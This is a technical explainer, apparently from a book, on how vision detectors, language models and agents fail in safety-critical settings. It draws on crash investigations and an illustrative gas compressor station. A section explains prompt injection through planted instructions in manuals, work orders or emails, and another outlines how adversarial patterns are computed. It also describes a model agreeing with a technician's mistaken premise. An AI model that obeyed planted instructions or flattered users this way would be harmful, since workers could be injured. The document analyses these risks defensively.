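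A car that brakes hard for a shadow on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision, so car makers have a safety reason to require more confidence before the car brakes. Every increase in that threshold means more missed or late detections. With a medical scan, there is usually time for a second look, which makes a false detection easier to correct than a miss. A doctor will examine a region that the model marks but may not return to one that it leaves blank.

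### What causes the errors

One cause of failure is that some objects and poses are rare in the training data. Ordinary site footage contains thousands of people walking upright but very few crouching, lying down or carrying a panel that hides their body. Someone who has fallen beside the shaft needs protection most, but the training data has few examples of people in that pose.

Collecting more pictures helps, but the number of possible combinations of conditions grows faster than the number of pictures. Ten conditions with five values each, such as lighting, distance, clothing and posture, give almost ten million combinations. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* with an aircraft collision-avoidance system that has only five input variables. Splitting four of them into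 100, 32, 32 and 60 ranges gives 6.1 million combinations. Their method removes combinations that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety, then requires at least one test in each of the rest. They note that such coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it.

Light and weather change the image. Low sun can saturate part of the sensor, which turns that part of the image white. Fog lowers the contrast between a person and the background. At night the camera needs a longer exposure, which blurs movement, or more amplification, which adds noise. These are covariate shifts in the sense used for the vibration model, because the pixels no longer resemble the training data even though a person in fog is still a person.

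A dirty lens can hide the same part of the scene for weeks. A displaced camera is harder to notice because the picture remains sharp. If someone knocks the station's camera three degrees to one side, everything 10 m away appears to move by about half a metre. The detector still finds every person, but the software may calculate that someone just inside the danger zone is outside it. A frozen video feed is worse, because the system may keep reporting an empty room after someone walks in.

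Models can also rely on incidental cues. If everyone in the training pictures wears an orange vest, the model can score well by detecting vests, and may then miss a visitor without one. A medical model can make the same mistake if most of its images of sick patients come from one type of scanner. Test pictures from the same site or hospital will not expose the problem, because they contain the same cue. A useful check is to test the model on pictures of people without vests and of vests that no one is wearing.

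Finally, some objects have no suitable label. A detector trained to find people, vehicles and bicycles has no class for a horse or a ladder lying across the floor. It may ignore the object or assign it to a familiar class. If the designers included a class for unknown objects, the detector may use that instead, and the decision rule then needs a sensible response.

### Errors that last from frame to frame

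A detector that misses a person in one video frame may detect them in the next, but extra frames help less when the errors are correlated. Suppose a detector misses 5% of people per frame. If errors in different frames are independent, the probability of missing someone in ten frames in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But if the same cause, such as glare or an unfamiliar pose, makes the detector miss the person in every frame, the probability is still 5%.

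Real systems lie between these extremes, and a small share of lasting errors is enough to dominate the result. Let *s* be the share of encounters in which something blinds the detector throughout, and *q* the miss rate per frame in the others, where errors are independent. Then:

probability of missing all *n* frames = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*ⁿ

If only a tenth of the 5% comes from lasting causes, *s* is 0.5%. After ten frames the second term is nearly zero, but the first has not shrunk. The detector would therefore miss about one person in 200 in all ten frames, and a hundred more frames would not help unless the person moved or the light changed.

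An aviation example shows how this affects a safety requirement. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers a camera on an aircraft that detects "no entry" signs while the aircraft taxis. The software examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six. A safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in no more than two of every 10,000 taxi operations. Pai treats the images as independent and uses the binomial formula to work back to a requirement for the detector. If *p* is the miss rate per image, the system fails when seven or more of the 12 images are misses:

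probability of failure = Σ (from *i* = 7 to 12) C(12, *i*) × *pⁱ* × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. The result meets the target as long as *p* is below about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which gives roughly one failure in 20,000 operations. If the misses come from causes that last through all 12 images, the same detector fails once in ten operations, which is 500 times the rate the target allows.

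Pai acknowledges that successive video images are "identically distributed but not independent". He argues that the formula can still be used to set requirements, but not to verify them. That argument holds only if someone tests the whole system on real sequences against the original target, because a detector can meet the 10% requirement per image and still miss the target by a wide margin.

A test set also provides less evidence when its images are correlated. Pai calculates that estimating the detector's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points with 99.9% confidence takes at least 26,393 independent images. A minute of video at 30 frames per second contains 1,800 images, but if they all show the same aircraft approaching the same sign in the same light, they provide little more evidence than a few photographs.

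### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the car's records. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The recorded classifications came from radar and lidar, so this was a failure of perception in general rather than of a camera, but camera systems use the same kinds of classes and trackers and can fail in the same way.

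| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
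| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected the woman in time but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross. She was moving across the road the whole time, but whenever the software changed her classification, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions. It treated objects in the "other" class as stationary, and it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

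This prevented the car from stopping in time. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 m from the point of collision and travelling at about 45 mph. Under Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the system could brake, stopping from that speed takes about 42 m. The software first detected an emergency at 1.2 seconds before impact, when only about 22 m remained.

The system then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms, and it expected the human operator to take over in an emergency. The system gave the operator no warning during that second. When the delay ended, braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the impact speed. Instead, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car struck the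 woman at 39 mph.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and removed the braking delay. Uber reported that when it replayed the crash data through a newer version, the system identified the pedestrian 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. That version included other changes, so the replay does not isolate the effect of the tracking fix. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, though by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph.

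### Recent investigations of driver assistance

Production cars with newer systems have also hit objects that an attentive driver could have seen. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, which uses a forward camera and radar to steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at 75 mph hit a stationary car that had been in clear view for about 12 seconds. Neither the Ford's driver nor its software braked, and the crash killed the stationary car's driver.

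In Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit a stopped car and pushed it into another, killing the drivers of both stopped cars. Two seconds before impact, the Ford's system was still tracking a moving car that had just swerved around the stopped ones. Six consecutive readings, recorded at five per second, then showed no vehicle ahead. The system first detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, 15 m away, with a confidence of zero out of five. Emergency braking required a five. A still image from the forward camera one second before impact shows the stopped car about 30 m ahead. The checks for a blocked camera found nothing unusual.

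The swerving car probably doesn't explain the six empty readings, because it was already in the next lane two seconds before impact. It may still have hidden the stopped cars until shortly before the crash, leaving little time to build up confidence in a detection. The NTSB thinks the late detection came from radar alone. The six readings also show why repeated frames offer limited protection, since all six shared the same darkness, stopped car and software.

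Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow for vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving, because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars and cause needless braking. Emergency braking, a separate function, remains available at higher speeds, but Ford told investigators that it did not expect current camera-and-radar systems to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake at night and at motorway speed.

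A second camera, which watches the driver, also failed to help in the Philadelphia crash. It recorded with high confidence that she was attentive because her eyes pointed towards the windscreen. A still image from the same camera shows her holding what looks like a phone in front of her. The system may have measured her gaze correctly, but gaze direction was a poor proxy for attention. She had also been drinking. The NTSB gave the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash.

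The same Ford model had performed well in official crash-avoidance tests. The tests of automatic braking for a stopped car ahead went up to 25 mph in the United States and about 50 mph in Europe. They did not measure how the system performs at 72 or 75 mph, when it has to recognise an object from much farther away and therefore from fewer pixels.

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras alone. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated how it behaves in glare, fog and airborne dust. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not recognise poor visibility, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the system lost track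 of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

NHTSA's investigation concerns a function that Tesla had fitted to detect when its cameras were performing badly. This is difficult to detect because a blank patch of image may mean an empty road or a road hidden by glare. Tesla later updated the function, and according to the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026 and estimated that it covered about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The investigation was still open in July.

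The count of nine crashes is not enough to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and the calculation also requires the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks Tesla for monthly mileage and for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

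Those distances would be more informative than a crash count, because an engineer can compare them with stopping distances. In an illustrative example, a car travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) brakes at 7 m/s² after a delay of 1.5 seconds. It covers 45 m during the delay and 64 m while braking, or 109 m in total. If its system detects a stopped car at 150 m in clear air but only at 60 m in fog, it can stop in time in clear air but not in fog. The detector is therefore dangerous in fog unless the car slows down or hands over to the driver early enough.

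### Adversarial patterns

An adversarial pattern is a change to an image or object that someone designs to make a model fail. An attacker with access to a neural network can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's score for "person". The attacker then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats the process. Each change is so small that a human viewer may not notice anything, but the effects of millions of changes add up in the score.

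An attacker needs access to the system to change a camera's digital image, but not to put a printed pattern on a sign or a shirt. The printed pattern has to work from different angles and distances and in different light, so attackers can test it on many simulated views while designing it. They may not need access to the target model either, since a pattern that fools one network sometimes fools another trained on similar data.

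People disagree about how much adversarial patterns matter for safety. Those who take them seriously point out that an attacker chooses the worst case, so the average error rate on ordinary images does not measure the risk. A pattern on a shirt also stays in view from frame to frame, so it produces an error that repeated frames cannot correct. Such patterns also show that the model relies on image features that people do not use, and a natural scene might disturb those features by chance, even without an attacker.

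Sceptics reply that anyone who can reach a road sign or a machine has simpler ways to cause harm, such as covering the sign or the lens. They would prioritise testing at night, in glare and with unusual poses. Official investigators attributed none of the Tempe, San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes to tampering, which supports that priority. But three crashes are too few to show that attacks are rare, and past accidents are a poor guide to what a deliberate attacker might do.

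Pai takes a position between these two. Machine-learning researchers usually treat robustness to disturbed images separately from ordinary accuracy. Pai argues that, for safety, errors on disturbed images and ordinary errors both come from an incomplete description of the conditions the model will meet, and he proposes one error budget to cover them. A single budget works for rain or sensor noise, because engineers can estimate how often they occur. It fits deliberate attacks less well, because an attacker who finds a working pattern can use it every time. Mathematical proofs can rule out errors caused by some small changes to an image, but they do not cover every object that might appear in front of a camera.

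Dust, darkness and crouching technicians deserve attention before deliberate attacks on the station's camera, because all three occur every week and few people can enter the compressor building. A camera that controls access to a public site needs protection against attacks from the start, because someone may gain from fooling it.

### Why average precision does not give the rate of dangerous misses

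Developers usually report a detector's quality as average precision on a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled pictures. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and its box overlaps the labelled box sufficiently, often by at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together. Precision has the same meaning as for alarms, and recall is another name for sensitivity, here the share of labelled objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision, and average precision summarises the whole trade-off as the area under the curve:

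average precision = ∫ (from 0 to 1) precision(*r*) d*r*, where *r* is recall

A perfect detector scores 1. Benchmarks often average the result again over many classes, so a good score for cars and chairs can offset a poor one for people.

The measure is useful for comparing detectors, but it gives every labelled object of a class the same weight. Suppose a test set contains 900 people standing far from a machine and 100 crouching beside it. Detector A finds 95% of those standing and 50% of those crouching, which makes 905 people. Detector B finds 90% of each group, or 900 people. If neither raises any false detections, average precision equals recall, so A scores 0.905 and B scores 0.900. Detector A wins the benchmark but misses half of the people in danger, while B misses a tenth of them. (These figures are illustrative.)

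Average precision also covers every confidence threshold, whereas an installed system uses only one. Ford's emergency braking acted only at the highest confidence level, so detections with lower scores could not trigger it, even if they might have raised a benchmark result. Because the benchmark scores each image separately, it cannot distinguish a detector that misses every person in one frame out of twenty from one that misses the same one person in twenty in every frame. Both miss 5% of the labelled people, but the first can detect them in the next frame.

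A rate of dangerous misses has to be defined in terms of the hazard. Pai, for example, derives the required recall from the tolerable number of missed signs. For the compressor station, the rate should be the share of entries in which a person reaches the shaft before the system responds, measured with the threshold and decision rule in use. The station's rate of one missed entry in 1,000 has the right form, but whether it applies on a given night depends on whether the test entries included people crouching in poor light with dust on the lens.

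## Language models, agents and combined systems: how they fail

Anyone who watches the camera's recordings can count the people it missed. The compressor station's language assistant instead writes a page of instructions, which can contain one dangerous line among nine correct ones.

Before technicians replace a bearing, they have to isolate the compressor from the gas in the pipeline and from electrical power. They stop the machine, then close and lock three valves: the inlet V-1, the outlet V-2, and V-3, a small bypass around V-1 that operators use to fill the compressor slowly at start-up. They open a vent, V-4, to release the trapped gas, and lock the electrical breaker B-1 in the off position. Finally they close the vent for a few minutes and watch the pressure gauge. If V-3 is still open, gas leaks in from the pipeline and the reading climbs. (The valves, and all numbers about the station,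 are illustrative.)

### How a model generates a procedure

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step a neural network processes all the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, *z*. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them:

probability of token *i* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*), summed over all tokens *j*

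The temperature, *T*, controls how often the software picks a less likely token. Suppose a draft has reached the words "close the inlet valve", and at *T* = 1 the probabilities for the next token are 90% for V-1, 9% for V-2 and 1% for a third valve. About one draft in eleven will name V-2, the wrong valve. At *T* = 0.5, that falls to about one in 100. As *T* approaches zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. This makes drafts more consistent, but if that token is wrong, almost every draft will contain the same error.

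*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, treats a model's answer as a draw from a distribution rather than a fixed response to a prompt. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) cites reports that repeated runs diverge by more than 20–30% on multi-step reasoning tasks. That figure is less alarming if changes in wording alone count as divergence.

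The 90% in the example is the probability that a token comes next in the text, not the probability that V-1 is the right valve, though good training brings the two closer together. Many current models generate long reasoning before the answer, which catches some errors. But the reasoning comes from the same process and can contain the same mistake.

### Errors in the isolation procedure

Hallucination is fluent output that is false or has no support in the model's sources. The assistant might add a step to close valve V-5 because many stations have one, even though this station does not. A technician who looks for V-5 will discover the error. An omission is more dangerous. If a draft leaves out V-3 and ends with "the compressor is now isolated", that sentence is false, but nothing in the draft shows that a valve is missing. Vinay attributes such errors to models that maximise the likelihood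 of the wording rather than its truth.

Developers reduce hallucination by giving the model the plant's own documents, but the model can misread a correct source. The station's manual might allow V-3 to stay open during a visual inspection but require it to be closed before anyone opens a pipe. A draft that includes only the first half of that rule can still cite the correct page, and the citation makes the supervisor less likely to check it. Aviation has thousands of such pages. Regulators order inspections and repairs through airworthiness directives, usually published as complex PDF files. Drop (2026), in *LLM-assisted Data Structuring and Analysis for Improving Aircraft Maintenance*, notes that attempts to process them automatically often fail because their structure, terminology and content vary widely.

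Answers can also change with the wording of the request. The assistant may list every valve and the breaker when asked for "the full isolation procedure for a bearing replacement", but only the valves when asked "what do I shut before changing the bearing?", because "shut" suggests valves. Vinay reports that small differences in phrasing, format or input order can markedly change a model's behaviour even when the meaning stays the same. An average error rate does not show this variation. If one draft in fifty is wrong overall, the error rate could be 1% for nine-tenths of requests and 11% for the remaining tenth, which new technicians phrase differently.

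Some requests contain an error. A technician might write that a contractor took out V-3 last year, so closing V-1 and V-2 should be enough. The drawing still shows V-3, but the assistant may agree anyway. Developers tune language models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A useful answer would point out the conflict and ask someone to check whether V-3 is still there, since the drawing could be out of date. Vinay describes a related failure, in which a model given an incomplete request settles on one interpretation without asking for clarification. If the station had two compressors, a model asked to "isolate the compressor" could write an otherwise correct procedure for the wrong one.

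Long exchanges create another risk because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Early in the shift, the supervisor mentions that breaker B-1 also powers an oil pump, which must run until the shaft has cooled. Forty messages later, the software has dropped or condensed that part of the conversation to make room, and the new draft tells technicians to lock B-1 off immediately. The model raises no error because, as Vinay explains, the lost text does not exist for it. Context windows have grown, and one procedure will rarely fill one, but a day of logs, drawings and messages might.

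Finally, the model can change. If the station uses it over the internet, the supplier can replace it overnight without changing its name or interface. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) lists model updates among the changes AI systems may be sensitive to. A model that is better on average may still be worse at this station's procedures. The supplier can also alter the system's behaviour without retraining the model, for instance by sending simple requests to a cheaper model or shortening the text it receives. Vinay warns that such cost-saving measures can reduce accuracy without triggering an alert.

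Repeating the acceptance test after each update can miss a substantial rise in errors. Suppose the station tests 200 requests, and an update doubles the error rate from 2% to 4%. The old version would make four errors on average. The new one has roughly a one-in-ten chance of making four or fewer, which would make it look no worse. Fixing the model version in the contract prevents unexpected changes until the supplier retires that version. Engage 2's *ChatMET final technical report*, from a European aviation project, has a separate set of requirements for selecting a language model and managing its lifecycle.

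### Why fluent errors are harder to notice than a bad score

If the vibration model's estimate for a bearing jumps from 3% to 90% overnight, the planner can plot the trend, compare it with the bearing at the other end of the shaft, and ask whether a sensor has come loose. But a procedure that omits V-3 has the same layout, grammar and tone as a correct one. Vinay observes that text that "sounds right" suppresses the usual cues to check it, and that other software, like people, can mistake a confident sentence for an established fact.

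The model's token probabilities cannot be used directly as a warning of error. "Close V-3", "shut V-3" and "isolate V-3" split the probability of one correct step, so each can score low even though the step is right. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens penalises long answers, however accurate they are. A step the model omits has no tokens to score. Operators can ask the model how confident it is, but the reply is also generated text, and "95% sure" means little until someone has measured how often such answers are right.

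The most obvious way to check a draft also misses omissions. A supervisor who looks up each line of the draft on the drawing will confirm that V-1, V-2, V-4 and B-1 are correct but miss V-3. To find V-3, the supervisor has to trace every pipe and cable that enters the compressor on the drawing and look for each one in the draft. That takes nearly as long as writing the procedure by hand, which removes much of the reason for having an assistant.

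### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a language model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. The station's assistant reads old work orders, suppliers' manuals and emails to draft a procedure, so anyone who can write in one of those documents can add an instruction for the assistant. Vinay cites systems that simply join outside text to their own instructions and pass the result to the model.

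Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. A well-written database program sends them separately, so a customer's name is treated as a name even if it looks like a command. A language model processes the operator's rules, the user's request and any documents together as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the operator's rules priority. This makes the model harder to mislead, but the priority is learned behaviour and can fail on inputs unlike those used in training.

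A stricter rule, such as never following an instruction found in a document, would make the assistant useless, because its job is to find instructions in documents. The draft must include "Close V-3 before opening any pipe," which comes from a manual. "Leave V-3 open until the new seal arrives" looks similar, but it may come from a two-year-old work order, and following it now would be dangerous. Telling the two apart requires knowing which document has authority, whether it is current and whom the writer was addressing. The old work order could mislead the assistant even though nobody intended an attack.

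The harm from a planted instruction depends on what the model can do. If it can only draft text, the supervisor may catch the bad draft, but a model that can also send messages, edit work orders or release equipment can carry out the instruction before anyone reads it.

### Agents: when a wrong word becomes an action

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by using software tools. The model generates a call to a tool, software runs the call and adds the result to the text, and the model generates the next call. For example, an agent might handle the paperwork for the bearing repair by fetching the drawing, drafting the isolation procedure and opening a work permit. When the technicians report that they have finished, the agent closes the permit, and the control room restores power. A wrong permit number is only a typing error in a draft, but in the call that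 closes a permit it can lead the control room to start a machine that someone is still working on.

Software rejects many faulty calls, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. Vinay separates these from outputs that have a valid form but break business rules, which can pass without any error. For example, an agent may enter permit 4417 instead of 4471, and the software may accept it because both permits exist. Tools can also fail, as when the permit database times out and returns an empty list, and the agent may then conclude that no permits are open. When several agents share a job, one can lose the shared record and continue with a different version of the facts. An agent may also repeat a step indefinitely without reporting a failure, in which case only a time limit will reveal the problem.

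Small error rates add up over many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the probability that all *n* steps succeed is *pⁿ*. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps would complete a 50-step task without error about 61% of the time. To do so 99% of the time, it would need to succeed at about 99.98% of steps.

Defenders of agents reply that this arithmetic leaves out correction. An agent can read an error message, notice that a result makes no sense and try again. If it repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do harm, the formula becomes:

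probability of success = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ

| Steps | No errors repaired | Half repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 37% | 82% |

(All at 99% reliability per step.)

Software development supports this reply. If each step succeeded 99% of the time and no mistakes were repaired, a 500-step job would succeed less than 1% of the time. Coding agents now complete jobs with hundreds of steps because a compiler or a test exposes many mistakes within seconds, and the agent can undo a bad change. Du and Chan count the automatic writing of verified logic for industrial controllers among the achievements of language models, and here too verification can catch errors in the model's draft before it reaches a machine.

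An agent working on a live plant has fewer such chances. Closing the vent and watching the gauge is a good test because the gas pressure does not depend on what the agent has concluded. An agent's review of its own plan is a weaker test, because an agent that overlooked V-3 on the drawing may overlook it again. Some actions also leave no time for repair. Restoring power to an occupied machine, for instance, can injure someone before the agent reads the next result. Safety depends on the value of *r* for dangerous errors, which can differ greatly from the average. For example, an agent might repair 99% of its rejected calls but none of the plans in which it omitted a valve.

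### Robots and vehicles that turn images into actions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in words, and generates movements for a robot or vehicle. Developers typically start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Some of these models generate movements as tokens, the way a language model generates words. If each token stands for one of 256 positions along a metre of travel, neighbouring positions are about 4 mm apart, which is precise enough to lift a toolbox but not to fit a bearing. Other models generate continuous movements and avoid this limit.

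These systems are more flexible, since a person can ask for "the wrench next to the red bucket" without anyone having programmed the system to recognize wrenches or buckets. But their errors are harder to trace. Investigators could trace the Tempe crash through the car's recorded object classes and predicted paths, while a single network that turns pixels into movements may leave no such record. Some models also generate a written explanation, but it may not describe what determined the movement.

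A wrong observation can lead to a plan that is logical but unsafe. Suppose an inspection robot at the station photographs the position indicator on V-1, and dirt makes the open valve look closed. Since V-2 and V-3 are closed, the model concludes that the section is isolated and that the technicians can open the vent and then the pipe. A supervisor who reviews the plan will find no flaw in its reasoning, because the error comes from the photograph. A car can fail in the same way if its model describes a foggy road as clear and concludes that the car can keep its speed.

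*MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models that accept images, sound and text recognise danger. It used 1,196 short scenarios in four categories, two of which, physical harm and property damage, matter most for a plant. Each unsafe scenario is paired with a safe one that differs in only one or two conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed the scenarios, other models generated the pictures and sounds, and people removed unrealistic cases. Each model ran five times. The table shows the share of scenarios judged correctly by each of three models.

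| Model | Physical harm, safe | Physical harm, unsafe | Property damage, safe | Property damage, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Omni2.5-3B | 92.6% | 69.3% | 86.6% | 66.6% |
| Gemini-Flash-2.5 | 78.6% | 80.6% | 59.3% | 84.6% |
| OmniVinci | 42.0% | 70.0% | 16.6% | 92.6% |

Across all four categories, the best average was about 64.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were better for physical harm, where the small Qwen model recognised more than nine in ten safe scenes. OmniVinci recognised 92.6% of unsafe property scenes, but it also called more than four in five safe ones unsafe. Luong and colleagues found that models often based their answers on one worrying detail and disregarded evidence that the situation was safe. At the compressor station, such a model could raise an alarm for every technician near the shaft, including those who have locked the breaker.

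False alarms would be common even with the better-balanced Gemini model. If one scene in 100 were dangerous, the model's error rates for physical harm would produce about 26 false alarms for every true one. The models in the table are not the strongest of late 2026, and newer ones may do much better.

Luong and colleagues tested three models and found that accuracy rose significantly when written descriptions replaced the pictures. They conclude that the models have trouble extracting the relevant facts from images. That is plausible, but the comparison favours text. Another model had generated the pictures from those same descriptions, so the text may state outright a detail that is small or unclear in the image. Real photographs from a dusty plant would be even harder to interpret than generated ones.

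### Language models above a controller

In most of the work on vehicles and plants that Du and Chan survey, a language model does not move the machinery directly. It sets goals or limits every few seconds or minutes, and a conventional controller does the fast work. They describe the effect of a wrong goal with a short piece of mathematics. Let θ* be the ideal setting and δ the language model's error, so that the controller receives θ* + δ. If the controller's output changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in the setting, then:

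change in the control signal ≤ *L* × |δ|

Suppose the ideal pressure target is 60 bar and the model sets it to 62. If the controller moves a valve by at most 3 percentage points for each bar, the 2-bar error moves the valve by at most 6 points. A controller that tolerates disturbances of that size will keep the pressure stable, though slightly off 60 bar.

This works only if someone can say how often δ exceeds a given size, and Du and Chan accept that large errors may be more common than familiar distributions suggest. They call their stability argument a design template, not a theorem. The approach also suits numerical outputs better than choices between operating modes. If the model selects "start-up" when the plant needs "maintenance", the error can't be meaningfully measured in bar, and the controller may behave quite differently from how it should.

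Delay creates errors even when the model reasons correctly. If the model takes 20 seconds to answer while the pressure rises by 0.2 bar per second, the pressure will be 4 bar higher than the reading the answer was based on. When a call to the model fails, the controller usually keeps the last setting, which may no longer be suitable. Du and Chan identify the widespread lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem, and observe that assurances often weaken as capabilities grow. CISA and its partner agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions in operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment.

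### Assistants that read sensors and predictive models

Troubleshooting assistants combine a language model with the kind of data a predictive model uses. *Dependable LLM-Supported Troubleshooting*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes the institute's prototype for factories, which draws on live and historical machine data, logs and manufacturing software. *Towards Dependable LLM Based Systems in Manufacturing Supplementary Material* (2026) describes how such an assistant handles a user's request. Software adds the product's history and uses tools to gather more context, the language model generates a first response, and more software processes that response before the user sees it.

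An error can enter at any of these points. The history may belong to a different machine. A tool may return last week's readings. The model may misinterpret good data, or the final processing may cut a warning to fit the screen. An engineer who sees only the final answer cannot tell which error occurred, so the assistant needs to keep the intermediate results.

Putting a prediction into words can also remove the information that made it usable. Suppose the vibration model gives a bearing a 15% chance of failing within thirty days, based on a week in which a third of the readings were missing, and the assistant writes that the bearing is "probably fine". That is a fair summary of 15%, but with the costs used earlier an inspection is worthwhile above 2%, and the planner no longer sees the probability or knows that readings were missing. If the accelerometer has frozen at a normal value, the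 assistant may add that vibration has been reassuringly steady. The planner now seems to have two separate assessments, one from the predictive model and one from the language model, but both depend on the same broken sensor.

In *AviationLMM*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) go further and propose a single model for radio conversations, radar tracks, aircraft sensors, video and documents. The researchers, who work for China Southern Airlines and its digital subsidiary, argue that existing aviation language models work only with text, so they cannot tie their answers to sensor or video evidence. A model with all these inputs could detect when a pilot's report contradicts a sensor. They also warn that many models of this kind assume every input is present, and that performance can fall significantly when a sensor fails or a connection drops. This weakness matters for a troubleshooting assistant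 because people will consult it mostly when something has broken. The paper sets out a design and a research programme but does not test a working system.

### The Lufthansa troubleshooting assistant

Lufthansa Group has explored such an assistant for aircraft with EASA through an Innovation Partnership Contract, under which companies and the agency examine real applications. EASA's agenda for its AI Days (2025) lists a session on 28 August titled "Investigation of an LLM-based troubleshooting assistant". EASA's announcement after the event (2025) confirms the project but gives no accuracy figures, number of test cases or error rate.

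In an undated account of its trials with ChatGPT, Lufthansa Group suggests that the model can help diagnose aircraft problems and propose repairs. A 2024 release from Lufthansa Industry Solutions, *High legal certainty when using AI in maintenance*, describes an AI Maintenance Assistant, already in use at Lufthansa, that works with text, images and video. The testing company TÜV SÜD and the software firm Calvin Risk evaluated the assistant, and Lufthansa Industry Solutions claims that it meets key requirements of the EU's AI Act. Such an evaluation covers areas such as transparency and risk management, and the release does not report how often the assistant finds the right fault. It also does not mention the EASA project, which may concern a different product.

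Troubleshooting is easier to score than an isolation procedure, because mechanics eventually learn whether a repair fixed the fault. Lufthansa could give the assistant the symptoms from past faults and compare its suggestions with the repairs that worked. As with the vibration model, the test would have to exclude notes that mechanics wrote after they had found the cause.

How much evidence an airline needs for a tool depends on how the tool's output is checked. In its 2026 paper, EASA proposes that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone verifies its output fully and independently. If people rely on the output without such a check, EASA proposes qualifying the tool to a level that matches the risk. A mechanic can verify some of a troubleshooting assistant's output but not all of it. If the assistant suggests a faulty valve, the mechanic can test the valve before replacing it.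 But if it lists three possible causes and omits the real one, testing those three will not identify the missing cause.

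## What can be proved about each kind of model

When a mechanic tests a suspected valve, the result applies to that valve. Testing a model is similar, because each test covers a single input. Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that for every input in a stated set, the model's output satisfies a stated property. With *f* for the model, *X* for the set and *P* for the property:

for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) satisfies *P*

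The set *X* usually contains far more inputs than anyone could test. The proof doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, so it still holds under distribution shift, which can invalidate a measured error rate, as long as the inputs stay inside *X* and nobody retrains the model. The hard part is finding a set and a property that matter for safety and that a computer can handle.

### Local robustness

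For classifiers, researchers most often try to prove local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input do not change the class. Suppose a model assigns class *c* to the input *x₀*. It is locally robust there, with radius *ε*, if:

for every *x* that differs from *x₀* by at most *ε* in each number, score of *c* at *x* > score of *j* at *x*, for every other class *j*

In an image whose values run from 0 to 255, a radius of 1 lets each value rise or fall by one level. Researchers often rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and write this radius as 1/255.

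### Bounding a network's output

A tiny network shows how a proof works. It has two inputs, *x₁* between 0.9 and 1.1 and *x₂* between 0.4 and 0.6. The ReLU function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

*h₁* = ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*)

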